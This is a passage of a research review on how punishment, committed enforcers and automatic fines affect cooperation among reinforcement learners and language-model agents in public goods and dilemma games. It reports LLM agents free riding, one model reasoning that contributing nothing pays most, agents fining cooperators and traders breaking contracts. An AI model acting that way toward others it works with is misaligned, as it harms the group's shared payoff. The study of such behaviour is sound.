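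Agents cooperated more when outsiders did the punishing, but they never stopped punishing some cooperators. Adding punishment by partners raised cooperation further but gave the lowest total reward, because agents had twice as many chances to make a mistake that lost a lot of reward.

A committed enforcer would not have punished cooperators in the early episodes or become less strict later. Dasgupta and Musolesi did not include one, so we don't know how much faster the other agents would have learned with one.

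### The advantage of committing first

In game theory, a Stackelberg leader is a player who commits to a strategy before the other player chooses one. The follower responds with whatever is best for itself, and the leader picks its commitment with that response in mind. The Stackelberg value is the leader's payoff under the best possible commitment.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied games in which the follower has to learn its response over many rounds. Regret is the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Deng and colleagues prove that, in two-player games where none of the learner's actions is always a poor choice, a leader can secure almost the Stackelberg value per round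 against any such learner. The leader can do this by playing its fixed Stackelberg strategy every round, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes.

The running example shows how this works, again with a dilemma strength of 0.5, a fine of 0.8 and a fee of 0.1. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
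| **Leader cooperates and fines defectors** | 1, 1 | −0.6, 0.7 |
| **Leader defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A committed enforcer always plays the first row, so in each round the learner gets 0.3 less from defecting than from cooperating. Suppose the learner's total regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most 100, so it has defected at most 333 times, or in 3.3% of rounds. After a million rounds, the limit is 0.3%.

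With a fine of 0.3, defecting against the enforcer gives the learner a payoff of 1.2, which is 0.2 more than it gets by cooperating. By the same reasoning, the learner can therefore cooperate in at most 5% of the first 10,000 rounds, and the enforcer's average payoff approaches −0.6. A learner exploits a fixed policy whenever the fine it expects is smaller than its gain from defecting, and a better learner does so more thoroughly.

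The committed enforcer does not collect the full Stackelberg value either. With a fine of 0.8, the leader could instead commit to defecting at random in just under 37.5% of rounds and playing the first row otherwise. The learner would still do marginally better by cooperating, and the leader would earn about 1.19 per round to the learner's 0.44. A leader that could defect and also fine defectors would earn even more, because the learner would accept −0.5 in every round to avoid −0.8. An equal split therefore depends on the enforcer's owner choosing not to use all the bargaining power that commitment provides.

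Adapting to the learner adds little in a game this simple. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has only two actions, no adaptive leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. With three or more actions, a leader sometimes can. Many standard algorithms nearly always pick the action that has earned most so far, so a leader can let one action build up a good record and then exploit the learner's slowness to abandon it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that such a leader may bring about situations that a fixed commitment never would. Learners can protect themselves with a stronger rule, under which they would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

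The guarantee also depends on the leader knowing enough about the learner to choose the right commitment. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a leader cannot always learn this through repeated play unless it can assume more about how the learner learns. An enforcer mainly needs to know how much the learner gains by defecting. An operator who is unsure can set a high fine, although this makes any mistaken fine more harmful.

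A leader facing several learners is not guaranteed to earn the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less, and proves a weaker guarantee for such games.

The earlier group of four has a similar problem. Its one enforcer cannot deter three defectors at once, so none of them has any regret from defecting, and no-regret learners can keep defecting indefinitely.

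### When cooperators have to pay for the fines

In some experiments with reinforcement learners, punishing is a fixed part of cooperating. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square lattice, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours at a dilemma strength of 0.1. In each round, every cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, and it lost some payoff for each one it punished. The model therefore had no second-order free riders (cooperators who never punish) and no antisocial punishers (agents who punish cooperators).

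Without punishment, about 47% of the learners cooperated. They could see how many of their neighbours had cooperated and learned to respond to that number. When the fee for punishing was low, larger fines raised cooperation steadily. With a fee of 0.4, however, fines up to 0.62 reduced cooperation to almost nothing, well below its level without punishment, while a fine of 0.63 produced high cooperation.

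The incentives explain most of this. A defector gains 0.4 in total from its four neighbours. If all four cooperate, it loses 0.8 times the fine on average, so even then the fine must exceed 0.5 to deter defection. If some neighbours defect, it faces fewer fines, and it would have to pay fees itself if it cooperated. Learners avoided cooperation because of these fees. Committed enforcers pay the fees, so the learners around them can cooperate without paying.

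With a fine of 1 and a fee of about 0.5, runs with identical settings could end in either nearly full cooperation or nearly full defection. Cooperation declined at first, and the outcome then depended on whether the remaining cooperators formed a compact cluster. When Zhao and colleagues started the simulation with a round patch of cooperators, the patch grew steadily. A block of committed enforcers might serve as such a patch, although packing bots together worked worst in Shen and colleagues' study of agents that learn by imitation.

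Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, removed the fee. Their 40,000 learners played overlapping public goods games in groups of five, and the environment took a fixed amount from every defector for each cooperating neighbour. This punishment is a rule of the game that no player pays for or can misuse, so again neither second-order free riding nor antisocial punishment can occur.

Without fines, the learners began to cooperate only when the multiplier of the public good reached 5, the group size. A fine of 0.5 per cooperating neighbour lowered this threshold to 4.3. At that multiplier, a player gains 0.7 by defecting in all five of its groups, and fines from two cooperating neighbours outweigh the gain. Larger fines lowered the threshold further, but a fine of 1.1 gave erratic results, with full cooperation at a multiplier of 3.0 and none at 3.1. A higher multiplier makes cooperating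 more attractive, so the collapse probably came from unstable training.

The learners could also recover from universal defection, which imitators could not have done. At a multiplier of 4.5, they went from no cooperation to full cooperation within 30 rounds of training. At 4.0, random exploration briefly raised cooperation to about 55% before it collapsed.

### How many fixed agents are needed?

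No published study appears to have varied the number of fixed, fee-paying punishers among reinforcement learners. Two experiments come close.

The older study, *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019), had five agents gather apples in a grid world where a rule forbade taking more than three at a time. Four agents always obeyed the rule, and their training also rewarded them for reducing the harvest of any agent that a detector had identified as a violator. Their compliance was fixed, but they learned how to carry out this boycott. The next table shows average harvests at different boycott strengths. When all five agents obeyed the rule and nobody boycotted, each collected 984.7.

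| Boycott strength | The violator | Each compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1,063.3 | 976.0 |
| **0.5** | 1,013.9 | 963.8 |
| **1.0** | 891.7 | 949.5 |
| **1.5** | 871.7 | 948.6 |
| **2.0** | 818.0 | 909.9 |

Violating the rule stopped benefiting the violator at a boycott strength somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.0, the boycott left the four compliant agents with 106 fewer apples in total and the violator with 172 fewer. At 2.0, the compliant agents lost 264 and the violator lost 245. The extra severity wasn't worthwhile, because it took more additional apples from the compliant agents than from the violator.

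Sun and colleagues then used ten agents, eight of them always compliant. The boycott was much weaker against two violators than against one. At strength 2.0, it cut a lone violator's harvest from 935 to 481, far below the 728 the agent would have collected by complying. When both remaining agents violated the rule, each collected 678, and either would have gained only 5 by complying.

Sun and colleagues assigned each agent to obey or violate the rule, trained it accordingly and compared the harvests, so no agent in these experiments learned to comply on its own. They also made every compliant agent boycott, which excluded second-order free riding. Their detector made no mistakes in the results above, so compliant agents had no reason to boycott one another. The compliant share was always 80%, and they leave the minimum share as an open question.

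Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of fixed agents, but these agents imposed no fines. Ten agents met in random pairs. An agent that cooperated lost 1 unit of payoff and gave its partner 5. A central rule labelled an agent good if it had cooperated with a good partner or defected against a bad one, and bad otherwise. The fixed agents cooperated only with good partners, and the rest were Q-learners.

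The learners almost always ended up defecting when there were no fixed agents, but they reliably cooperated when two of the ten agents were fixed. The change was abrupt. A simple deterrence calculation gives roughly the same threshold. A learner that defects against a good partner saves 1 but loses 5 if its next partner is a fixed agent, so defecting is no longer worthwhile when fixed agents make up more than a fifth of its partners. Two fixed agents are 22% of a learner's nine possible partners, while one is only 11%.

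The learners also adopted the fixed agents' whole policy, including the refusal to help bad partners. They saw only labels and rewards, so they were not copying it. An agent that cooperated with a bad partner was labeled bad itself, so the second-order free riders in this game were penalized. Refusing to cooperate also saves the enforcer 1, whereas imposing a fine would require a fee.

The result depended on the central rule. Without it, the agents had to learn for themselves whom to call good, and nothing prevented them from labelling a cooperator bad. The learners in this case cooperated only 30% of the time, even when half of the population followed a fixed policy.

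### Fixed or adaptive punishment

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive punishment. Its agents learn how to play, but they follow a separate rule for when to punish. Each agent trains a network to recognise which of another agent's actions would hurt it most, and treats those actions as defections. In the adaptive version, it punishes each defection with a probability equal to 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce the target's defections. In the fixed version, it punishes every defection.

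The researchers used four games in which agents move around a map. In the Coin Game, for example, an agent gains 1 for every coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The table shows the group's total reward, before fines and fees.

| Game | Adaptive | Always punish | Adaptive, untrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin Game** | 24.63 | 24.62 | 0.01 |
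| **Snowdrift** | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| **Stag hunt** | 18.96 | 18.96 | 0.01 |
| **Foraging** | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

Always punishing defection worked as well as adapting, because the other agents soon learned to avoid the fines and left little to punish. Recognising defection correctly mattered far more. Tang and colleagues also tested a method that gave agents a bonus for punishing in line with the group. Under this method, both agents in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

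These are not quite tests of committed enforcers, because the agents in the fixed version still learned whether to cooperate. Every agent also followed the punishment rule, so none could leave the punishing to others. In a simpler public goods game with five players, a free rider gained 0.4 and faced four punishers, so in theory a fine of just over 0.1 from each was enough. A single committed enforcer would have had to impose a fine of more than 0.4.

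Fixed and adaptive punishers differ most when their opponents do not respond to punishment. Against opponents programmed always to defect, the adaptive agents gradually stopped punishing, while the fixed version continued. In the Coin Game, the fine and the punisher's fee for imposing it were both 1.1. An agent that took the wrong coin and was fined lost only 0.1 overall, while the punisher lost 3.1. Someone could therefore ruin a committed enforcer, at little loss to themselves, by sending it agents that never learn.

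The adaptive rule has the opposite weakness, because after about ten periods without improvement it punishes only about one defection in ten. The expected fine in the Coin Game is then 0.11, against a gain of 1, so an agent that keeps defecting long enough can do so at a profit. Tang and colleagues report no test against an opponent that did this deliberately. A committed enforcer would keep punishing, which is the main reason to prefer a fixed policy against opponents that can learn.

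A slow learner can look the same as an opponent that never changes. The Q-learner described earlier, from a population of defectors, took about 3,200 rounds to learn that cooperating was the better choice. An adaptive punisher might have stopped fining it long before then, and without the fines, defecting would have been better.

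## Do language model agents punish, and does punishment change what they do?

Punishment deters defection among ordinary players only if someone will pay to punish and the punished player then defects less. A committed enforcer meets the first condition because its policy is fixed, but the second depends on how the learners respond. Experiments cast doubt on whether language model agents meet either condition. Some models reward where people would punish, some fine the wrong players, and fines often fail to raise contributions.

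### Rewards where people used fines

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of one language model play fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. It then decided how much of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool, which paid out 1.6 times what it received, split equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and fines, and each token bought either a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. Agents saw everyone's contributions, but their labels changed every round and they could not send messages.

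The design follows Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with people. The table gives averages per agent and round. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Tokens lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People (2006)** | 18.3 | 93% | near 0% at the end | 1.66 | not reported |
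| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
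| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

The last column is a calculation from the reported contributions and payoffs. Without punishment, an average contribution of c would give an average payoff of 40 + 0.6c, and rewards only move tokens from one agent to another. Any shortfall must therefore come from fines and fees. (This assumes that agents outside the sanctioning group also received the second 20 tokens, which the payoffs imply.)

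People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did while punishing about once for every 17 rewards. Rewards can in principle support cooperation if agents withhold them from free riders. When all seven agents are in one group, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. Six tokens spent on punishing that agent would cancel the gain, but doing the same with rewards would take 16 tokens for each contributor in every round. Once everyone contributes, punishers no longer spend anything, but rewarders spend the most. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models were using sanctions to deter anyone.

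The four models in the upper part of the table are conventional language models, and the o1 and o3-mini models are trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning models contributed less on average. At high effort, o3-mini also lost the most to punishment. Its agents ended up with 37 tokens a round, fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The results for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview come from single runs, while the others are averages of five.

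Because agents chose their own group, the experiment cannot show how being fined changes an agent's behaviour. An agent could free ride without being fined by joining the group without sanctions, which o1-mini did in 72% of its choices. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that this group could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most.

### Newer models defect without a mechanism

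Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these games in early 2025, and the gap between the two kinds of model seems to have closed since then, at least in one-shot games. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. The finding comes from *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark in which six models made more than 50,000 decisions while playing one another in five games, most of them social dilemmas. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the outcome when everybody defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome.

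| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Reputation, with the histories of former partners** | 0.227 | not given |
| **Reputation, with the partner's own recent history** | 0.321 | not given |
| **Repetition with the same partner** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracting** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With mediation, agents can hand their decision to a third party, whose action depends on which other agents have done the same. With contracting, they agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out.

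*CoopEval* does not include peer punishment, but its contracts are close to fines. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, with a dilemma strength of 0.5, a contract could require a lone defector to pay t to the cooperator it exploited. Against a cooperator, defecting would then earn 1.5 − t and cooperating would earn 1. Against a defector, cooperating would earn t − 0.5 and defecting would earn 0. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if t exceeds 0.5, the same threshold as for a fine that is certain to be imposed. The contract has no fee, and nothing is destroyed because the victim receives the payment.

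Its high score suggests that current models can respond to penalties when they know the terms before they act. Reputation is harder for an agent to use, because it has to work out from other agents' histories what it will lose later by defecting. Tewolde offers this difficulty as a possible reason for the low reputation scores, and notes that giving agents longer histories made the result worse. The ranking covers only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a different reputation system might well score higher.

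### Will language models pay to punish?

Despite the preference for rewards, models punish readily in some settings. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had four models play the observer in a one-shot game, watching one player divide 30 points with another. The observer has 10 points and can reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of them, which varies from 0 to 9 across trials. GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished more often than the 1,017 people who played the same game.

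The models also punished less selectively than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the fee rose. The models rarely punished an equal split, but their punishment rose sharply at a 16 to 14 split and stayed about as high for more unequal ones. The fee affected them less, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it was higher. Asking for an emotion rating before the decision raised punishment further, and the increase was larger in three of the four models than in people.

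Two of these models, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, also played the public goods game, where they mostly gave rewards. The observer's game gives the model no option to reward, and its prompt describes one unfair act and asks whether to punish it. Whether a model pays to punish therefore seems to depend a good deal on what else it can do and how the prompt presents the choice.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found a similar sensitivity in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents shared a fishery and could propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. Laws that would expel a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. In a controlled test of one such law, 8% of votes were in favour when the ballot named the victim, and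 55% were in favour when the expulsion lay in the future and the ballot showed no immediate effect. Expulsion mainly served to reduce demand for fish, so it is only loosely comparable to a fine for defecting. Still, the result suggests that a group of agents may write a penalty into its rules more readily than it will apply one to a particular member.

### Do fines raise contributions?

Herrmann and colleagues ran the punishment game in sixteen cities, and punishment increased contributions in most of them. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the same game with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, using models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each punishment point again took 3 tokens from its target. The table shows average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens, and how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token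 it contributed.

| Model size (billions) | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| **1.5** | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| **3** | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| **7** | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| **14** | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| **32** | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions were slightly lower with punishment at every model size, whereas in the human data that Teo uses for comparison they were about 12 tokens higher. At three sizes, the agents that contributed most also received the most punishment, which rewards free riding. If the last column counts punishment points, each extra token an agent contributed at 1.5 billion parameters brought a fine of about 1.9 tokens, on top of the 0.6 tokens it lost by contributing.

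The largest model punished low contributors instead. By the same calculation, an agent lost 0.75 in fines for each token it kept, more than the 0.6 it gained by keeping it. Contributions still did not rise, which suggests that the agents did not respond to fines even when the fines fell on low contributors.

Retaliation does not seem to explain the antisocial punishment. The correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment handed out in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, high contributors drew more punishment from the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate against. At 7 billion, however, first-round punishment fell mainly on low contributors.

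The agents may not have known that they had been fined. The prompts that Teo reprints list an agent's past contributions, its earnings and the others' contributions, but not any fines it received. If the punishment games used the same format, a fined agent could at most have noticed an unexplained drop in its earnings. Weak retaliation and weak deterrence would then be unsurprising, and would be little evidence of how a model behaves when the prompt includes the fine.

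The study is also a working draft by a single author and covers only one model family. The agents gave their punishment decisions as free text, and the program recorded zero when it could not read an answer, so the true amount of punishment may be higher. Wording made a large difference too. In the 14-billion-parameter model, calling the fines "points" instead of "deductions" lowered final contributions from 10.3 to 5.9, a bigger change than the one Teo attributes to punishment. In the 7-billion-parameter model, calling them "fees" raised contributions to 16.0, slightly above the level without punishment. So it is safer to conclude that punishment brought no clear gain than that it does harm.

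A larger study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), found more serious losses. It ran almost the same four-player game with twelve open models from several families, including Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

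The median model bought punishment in 97% of its games, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. At that rate, fees and fines destroy 10 tokens per agent, while full cooperation adds only 12. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions (rank correlation −0.84), although falling contributions could themselves have led to more punishment.

Most of this punishment seems unlikely to have achieved much. Without it, seven of eleven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 ended at 99% and 97% of the endowment. People usually contribute less over time, which gives punishers free riders to deter. A group in which nearly everyone contributes nearly everything has almost no free riders, so regular punishment must fall mostly on cooperators.

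### One manager with the power to fine

Punishment worked better when a single agent was responsible for it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played twenty rounds of a public goods game, and one of them could be a manager. The manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine took away 3, and each token spent on a reward added 3.

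Grok 3 and Qwen Plus contributed more often in groups with a manager, but most of the increase may have come from communication, because the managed groups could also exchange messages. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases with neither messages nor a manager, 95% with messages alone, and 100% with both. The corresponding figures for Qwen Plus were 0%, 62%, and 56–76%.

Mixed groups give a cleaner comparison because their agents could talk with or without a manager. Seyedin and colleagues formed six groups, each leaving out one of six models. With an elected manager, agents in all six groups contributed in 99–100% of cases. Without one, the share was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five groups that included Qwen, and 0.5 points lower in the group that did not. In the groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round.

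The manager's budget was about right for such a group. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20, and five tokens spent on punishing it take away 15, so ten tokens are enough to deter two free riders. Without a manager, four Claude agents were enough to keep a single Qwen agent contributing.

This is the best evidence here that the prospect of a fine can keep language model agents cooperating, but it isn't conclusive. The manager could also give rewards, and the elections themselves may have affected cooperation. Each set-up had at most five trials, and any contribution above zero counted as cooperation. The manager also chose whom to punish, so it was not a committed enforcer.

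### Strategies assigned in the prompt

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, avoided the question of whether a model wants to punish by telling each agent what to do. They rebuilt a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson with eight agents running on Llama-3-70B. The agents ate in groups of four and split the bill equally, so ordering an expensive meal was a way of defecting. Each prompt assigned one of four strategies:

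- a cooperator-punisher cooperates and punishes defectors,
- an easy-going cooperator cooperates and never punishes,
- a moralist also punishes agents that fail to punish,
- a reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, then cooperates from then on.

After each meal, the imitation rule described earlier, with a strength of 1, determined whether an agent would switch strategy. The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, one for each combination of two starting mixes and three fine conditions (a fine of 3, a fine of 6 and no stated fine). When the fine was stated, the fee was 1.

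When the researchers let the language model set the fine and fee, reluctant cooperators took over in both mixes. With either stated fine, cooperator-punishers and moralists took over instead. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that the model set fines too small to make defection unprofitable. The charts count strategies, so they do not show how often agents defected. Reluctant cooperators keep cooperating once they have been punished, so a population of them could in principle be fully cooperative.

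Because the simulations assigned each agent a strategy, they don't test whether agents choose to punish or whether punishment changes what they do. The punishers gave up payoff to punish, and the reluctant cooperators reformed, because their prompts included those instructions. The only other learning came from the imitation rule. The simulations do show that a language model can carry out an enforcer's policy. The agents' choice of meal matched the assigned strategy every time, and their punishments almost always did. A designer could therefore build something close to a committed enforcer with a prompt alone, at least for ten rounds in which no other agent tries to persuade it to abandon its policy.

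### Voluntary fines and automatic fines in a marketplace

Automatic rules can replace agents as enforcers. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared voluntary punishment with automatic rules among 18 traders running on DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could make only one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. It lost 1 unit of payoff for each item it made and gained 3 for each item of the other goods it consumed. A trader could defect by accepting its partner's goods and delivering nothing. The prompts told traders to care only about their own payoff. All traders could send messages and see their partners' past behavior.

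The researchers added programmed traders that always defected: 4 after round 50, 4 after round 100 and 8 after round 150. The table shows the average payoff that the original traders accumulated under four of the eight arrangements tested.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 (no programmed defectors) | Rounds 151–200 (16 programmed defectors) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
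| **Automatic governance** | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| **Messages only** | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| **Voluntary punishment** | 189 | 160 | 685 |

With voluntary punishment, a trader could spend 1 to take 3 from anyone it chose. The target did not learn who had punished it, but everyone heard that a punishment had occurred. This arrangement ranked last of the eight. Ng and Shen conclude that the market suffered from second-order free riding, in which traders left the punishing to others.

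That explanation does not fit the first column very well. If nobody had punished, the traders should have earned about as much as those who could only send messages. Instead, they earned 129 less over the first 50 rounds, before any programmed defector had arrived. They may have punished too much. Every unit spent on punishment destroys 4, so spending about 0.65 per trader per round would account for the whole gap. Ng and Shen do not report how many punishments there were, and they ran each arrangement only once, so both explanations are uncertain.

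Automatic governance is closer to a committed enforcer with an outside budget. A program monitored every trader and acted against any that defected in more than 40% of its recent trades, kept cheating the same partner, or produced or traded too little. It issued a warning first, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and finally a three-round suspension. No trader paid for the enforcement. Governance made no difference to payoffs before the programmed defectors arrived. Afterwards, payoffs held steady under governance but fell by 11% in the market with messages only.

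Fines could not have deterred the programmed defectors, which never changed their behaviour. If governance protected the market from these agents, it probably did so by suspending them. Under mediation, when both sides handed a trade to the mediator, the exchange went through and neither could cheat. Traders used the mediator for 58% of their trades, and there were no defections in the rest.

Contracting ranked first in *CoopEval*, but in this market it did worse than messages alone, with a total of 1,130. Traders rejected many contracts and broke about a fifth of those that came due, even though they lost 6 units for a breach. An arrangement that works in a simple matrix game may therefore fail when agents have to negotiate and carry out every deal.

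### Agents that do not adapt within an episode

The programmed defectors in the marketplace never adjust their behavior, and current language models show a milder form of the same rigidity. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how far five commercial models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) adjust to the stakes in a group game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If contributions total less than 120 units, all the players lose whatever they have left with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

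Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if the risk p is above one half. Yet four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive risk tested, from 10% to 100%. Four models also contributed when the risk was zero, where a contribution wastes money. Several of them answered correctly when asked separately which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but they kept contributing as before.

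The models reacted to other players, but rarely in the way that would have earned them the most. When five scripted partners contributed fixed amounts, the partners' behaviour explained 69–92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while the risk and its interaction with the partners' behaviour explained at most 5%. Of 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played only 186 perfectly, and in all of those the best strategy was to contribute an equal share anyway. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 often kept contributing after the outcome could no longer change.

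This game has no punishment, and a disaster that hits everybody differs from a fine on one defector. But deterrence works only if an agent changes its action when that action becomes less profitable, and these models mostly did not. The consequence for an enforcer depends on the agent's default behavior.

Fines are wasted on an agent that free rides by default. In the four-player public goods game, an enforcer would spend 5 tokens a round to take 15 from it. After ten rounds, the two would have lost 200 tokens in total, and the agent would still be contributing nothing. Suspending the agent or refusing to deal with it limits the damage without requiring it to learn.

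An agent that cooperates by default would do so without an enforcer. High contributions in a group with an enforcer are therefore weak evidence that the enforcer had an effect, unless the same models contribute less without one. A group of copies of one cooperative model is a particularly poor test, since it may never produce a defector to punish.

Stating the penalty in the prompt may work where experience of fines does not, because the agent can then consider it from its first move. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, telling agents in the prompt that only their own final payoff mattered made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stop contributing at zero risk. They still contributed a full share at a risk of 10%, and no more at 90%. An agent like this might obey a rule backed by any fine, even one smaller than its gain from defecting, but not respond to an increase in the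 fine. The deterrence condition would then predict its behaviour poorly.

Even if an agent never changes during a game, its operator can replace it afterwards. If operators keep the models that earn most, fines can influence which models they keep. Huynh and colleagues simulated such selection without fines. In a population of only six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. At a risk of 90%, groups under this selection reached the target in 47% of cases, compared with 76% when the simulation picked models at random.

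Qwen3-235B did well because a player that contributes less than others in the same game always keeps more. Skipping one payment of 2 units puts it at most 2 units ahead, so a fine of slightly more than 2 units would put it behind the players who paid in full. This would work even if the model played the same way throughout the game, as long as the fine showed up in the earnings that operators compare when they choose which model to use next.

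## Do language model agents follow a committed minority?

In the simulations with punishing bots, weak fines were enough to sustain cooperation because learners copied the enforcers. Experiments with language model agents show that a committed minority can change which name a whole population uses. There is much less evidence on whether agents copy others when doing so lowers their own payoff, and most of it suggests that they would not readily copy enforcers.

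### Replacing one convention with another

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game in which two randomly paired agents simultaneously pick a name. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The prompt lists an agent's last few interactions, including its partners' choices, but does not mention that the agent belongs to a population. Left alone, populations of up to 200 agents settled on a single name.

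The researchers then started populations in which every agent remembered only one of two names and introduced committed agents that always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted all the other agents. The "stronger" name is the one a population was more likely to settle on when it started with no history.

| Model | Population | Interactions remembered | To overturn the stronger name | To overturn the weaker name |
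|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-70B** | 48 | 3 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 24 | 5 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Llama-2-70B** | 24 | 5 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. Llama-2-70B needed a committed majority to overturn the stronger one.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), the study usually used for comparison with people, found a threshold of about 25%. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the researchers first paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm, then had confederates try to change it. The 25% threshold falls within the range for language models, but that range is so wide that the overlap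 means little.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the work to very large populations in *Indirect tipping*. They measured how likely a model was to choose each name after every possible history of three interactions, then used those probabilities in a mathematical model. With emotion words as the names and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B agents, a committed minority of 3% could replace "sadness" with "joy", while the reverse took more than 63%. Replacing "joy" with "anger" took 21%, and the reverse took 29%. "Trust" gave way to "anticipation" without any committed agents, and no number of committed agents could reverse the change.

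So there is no single critical share, even for one model. A committed group can sometimes exploit these differences by first moving the population to a third name that is easier to establish and to leave, but fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate name needed less total commitment than the direct change.

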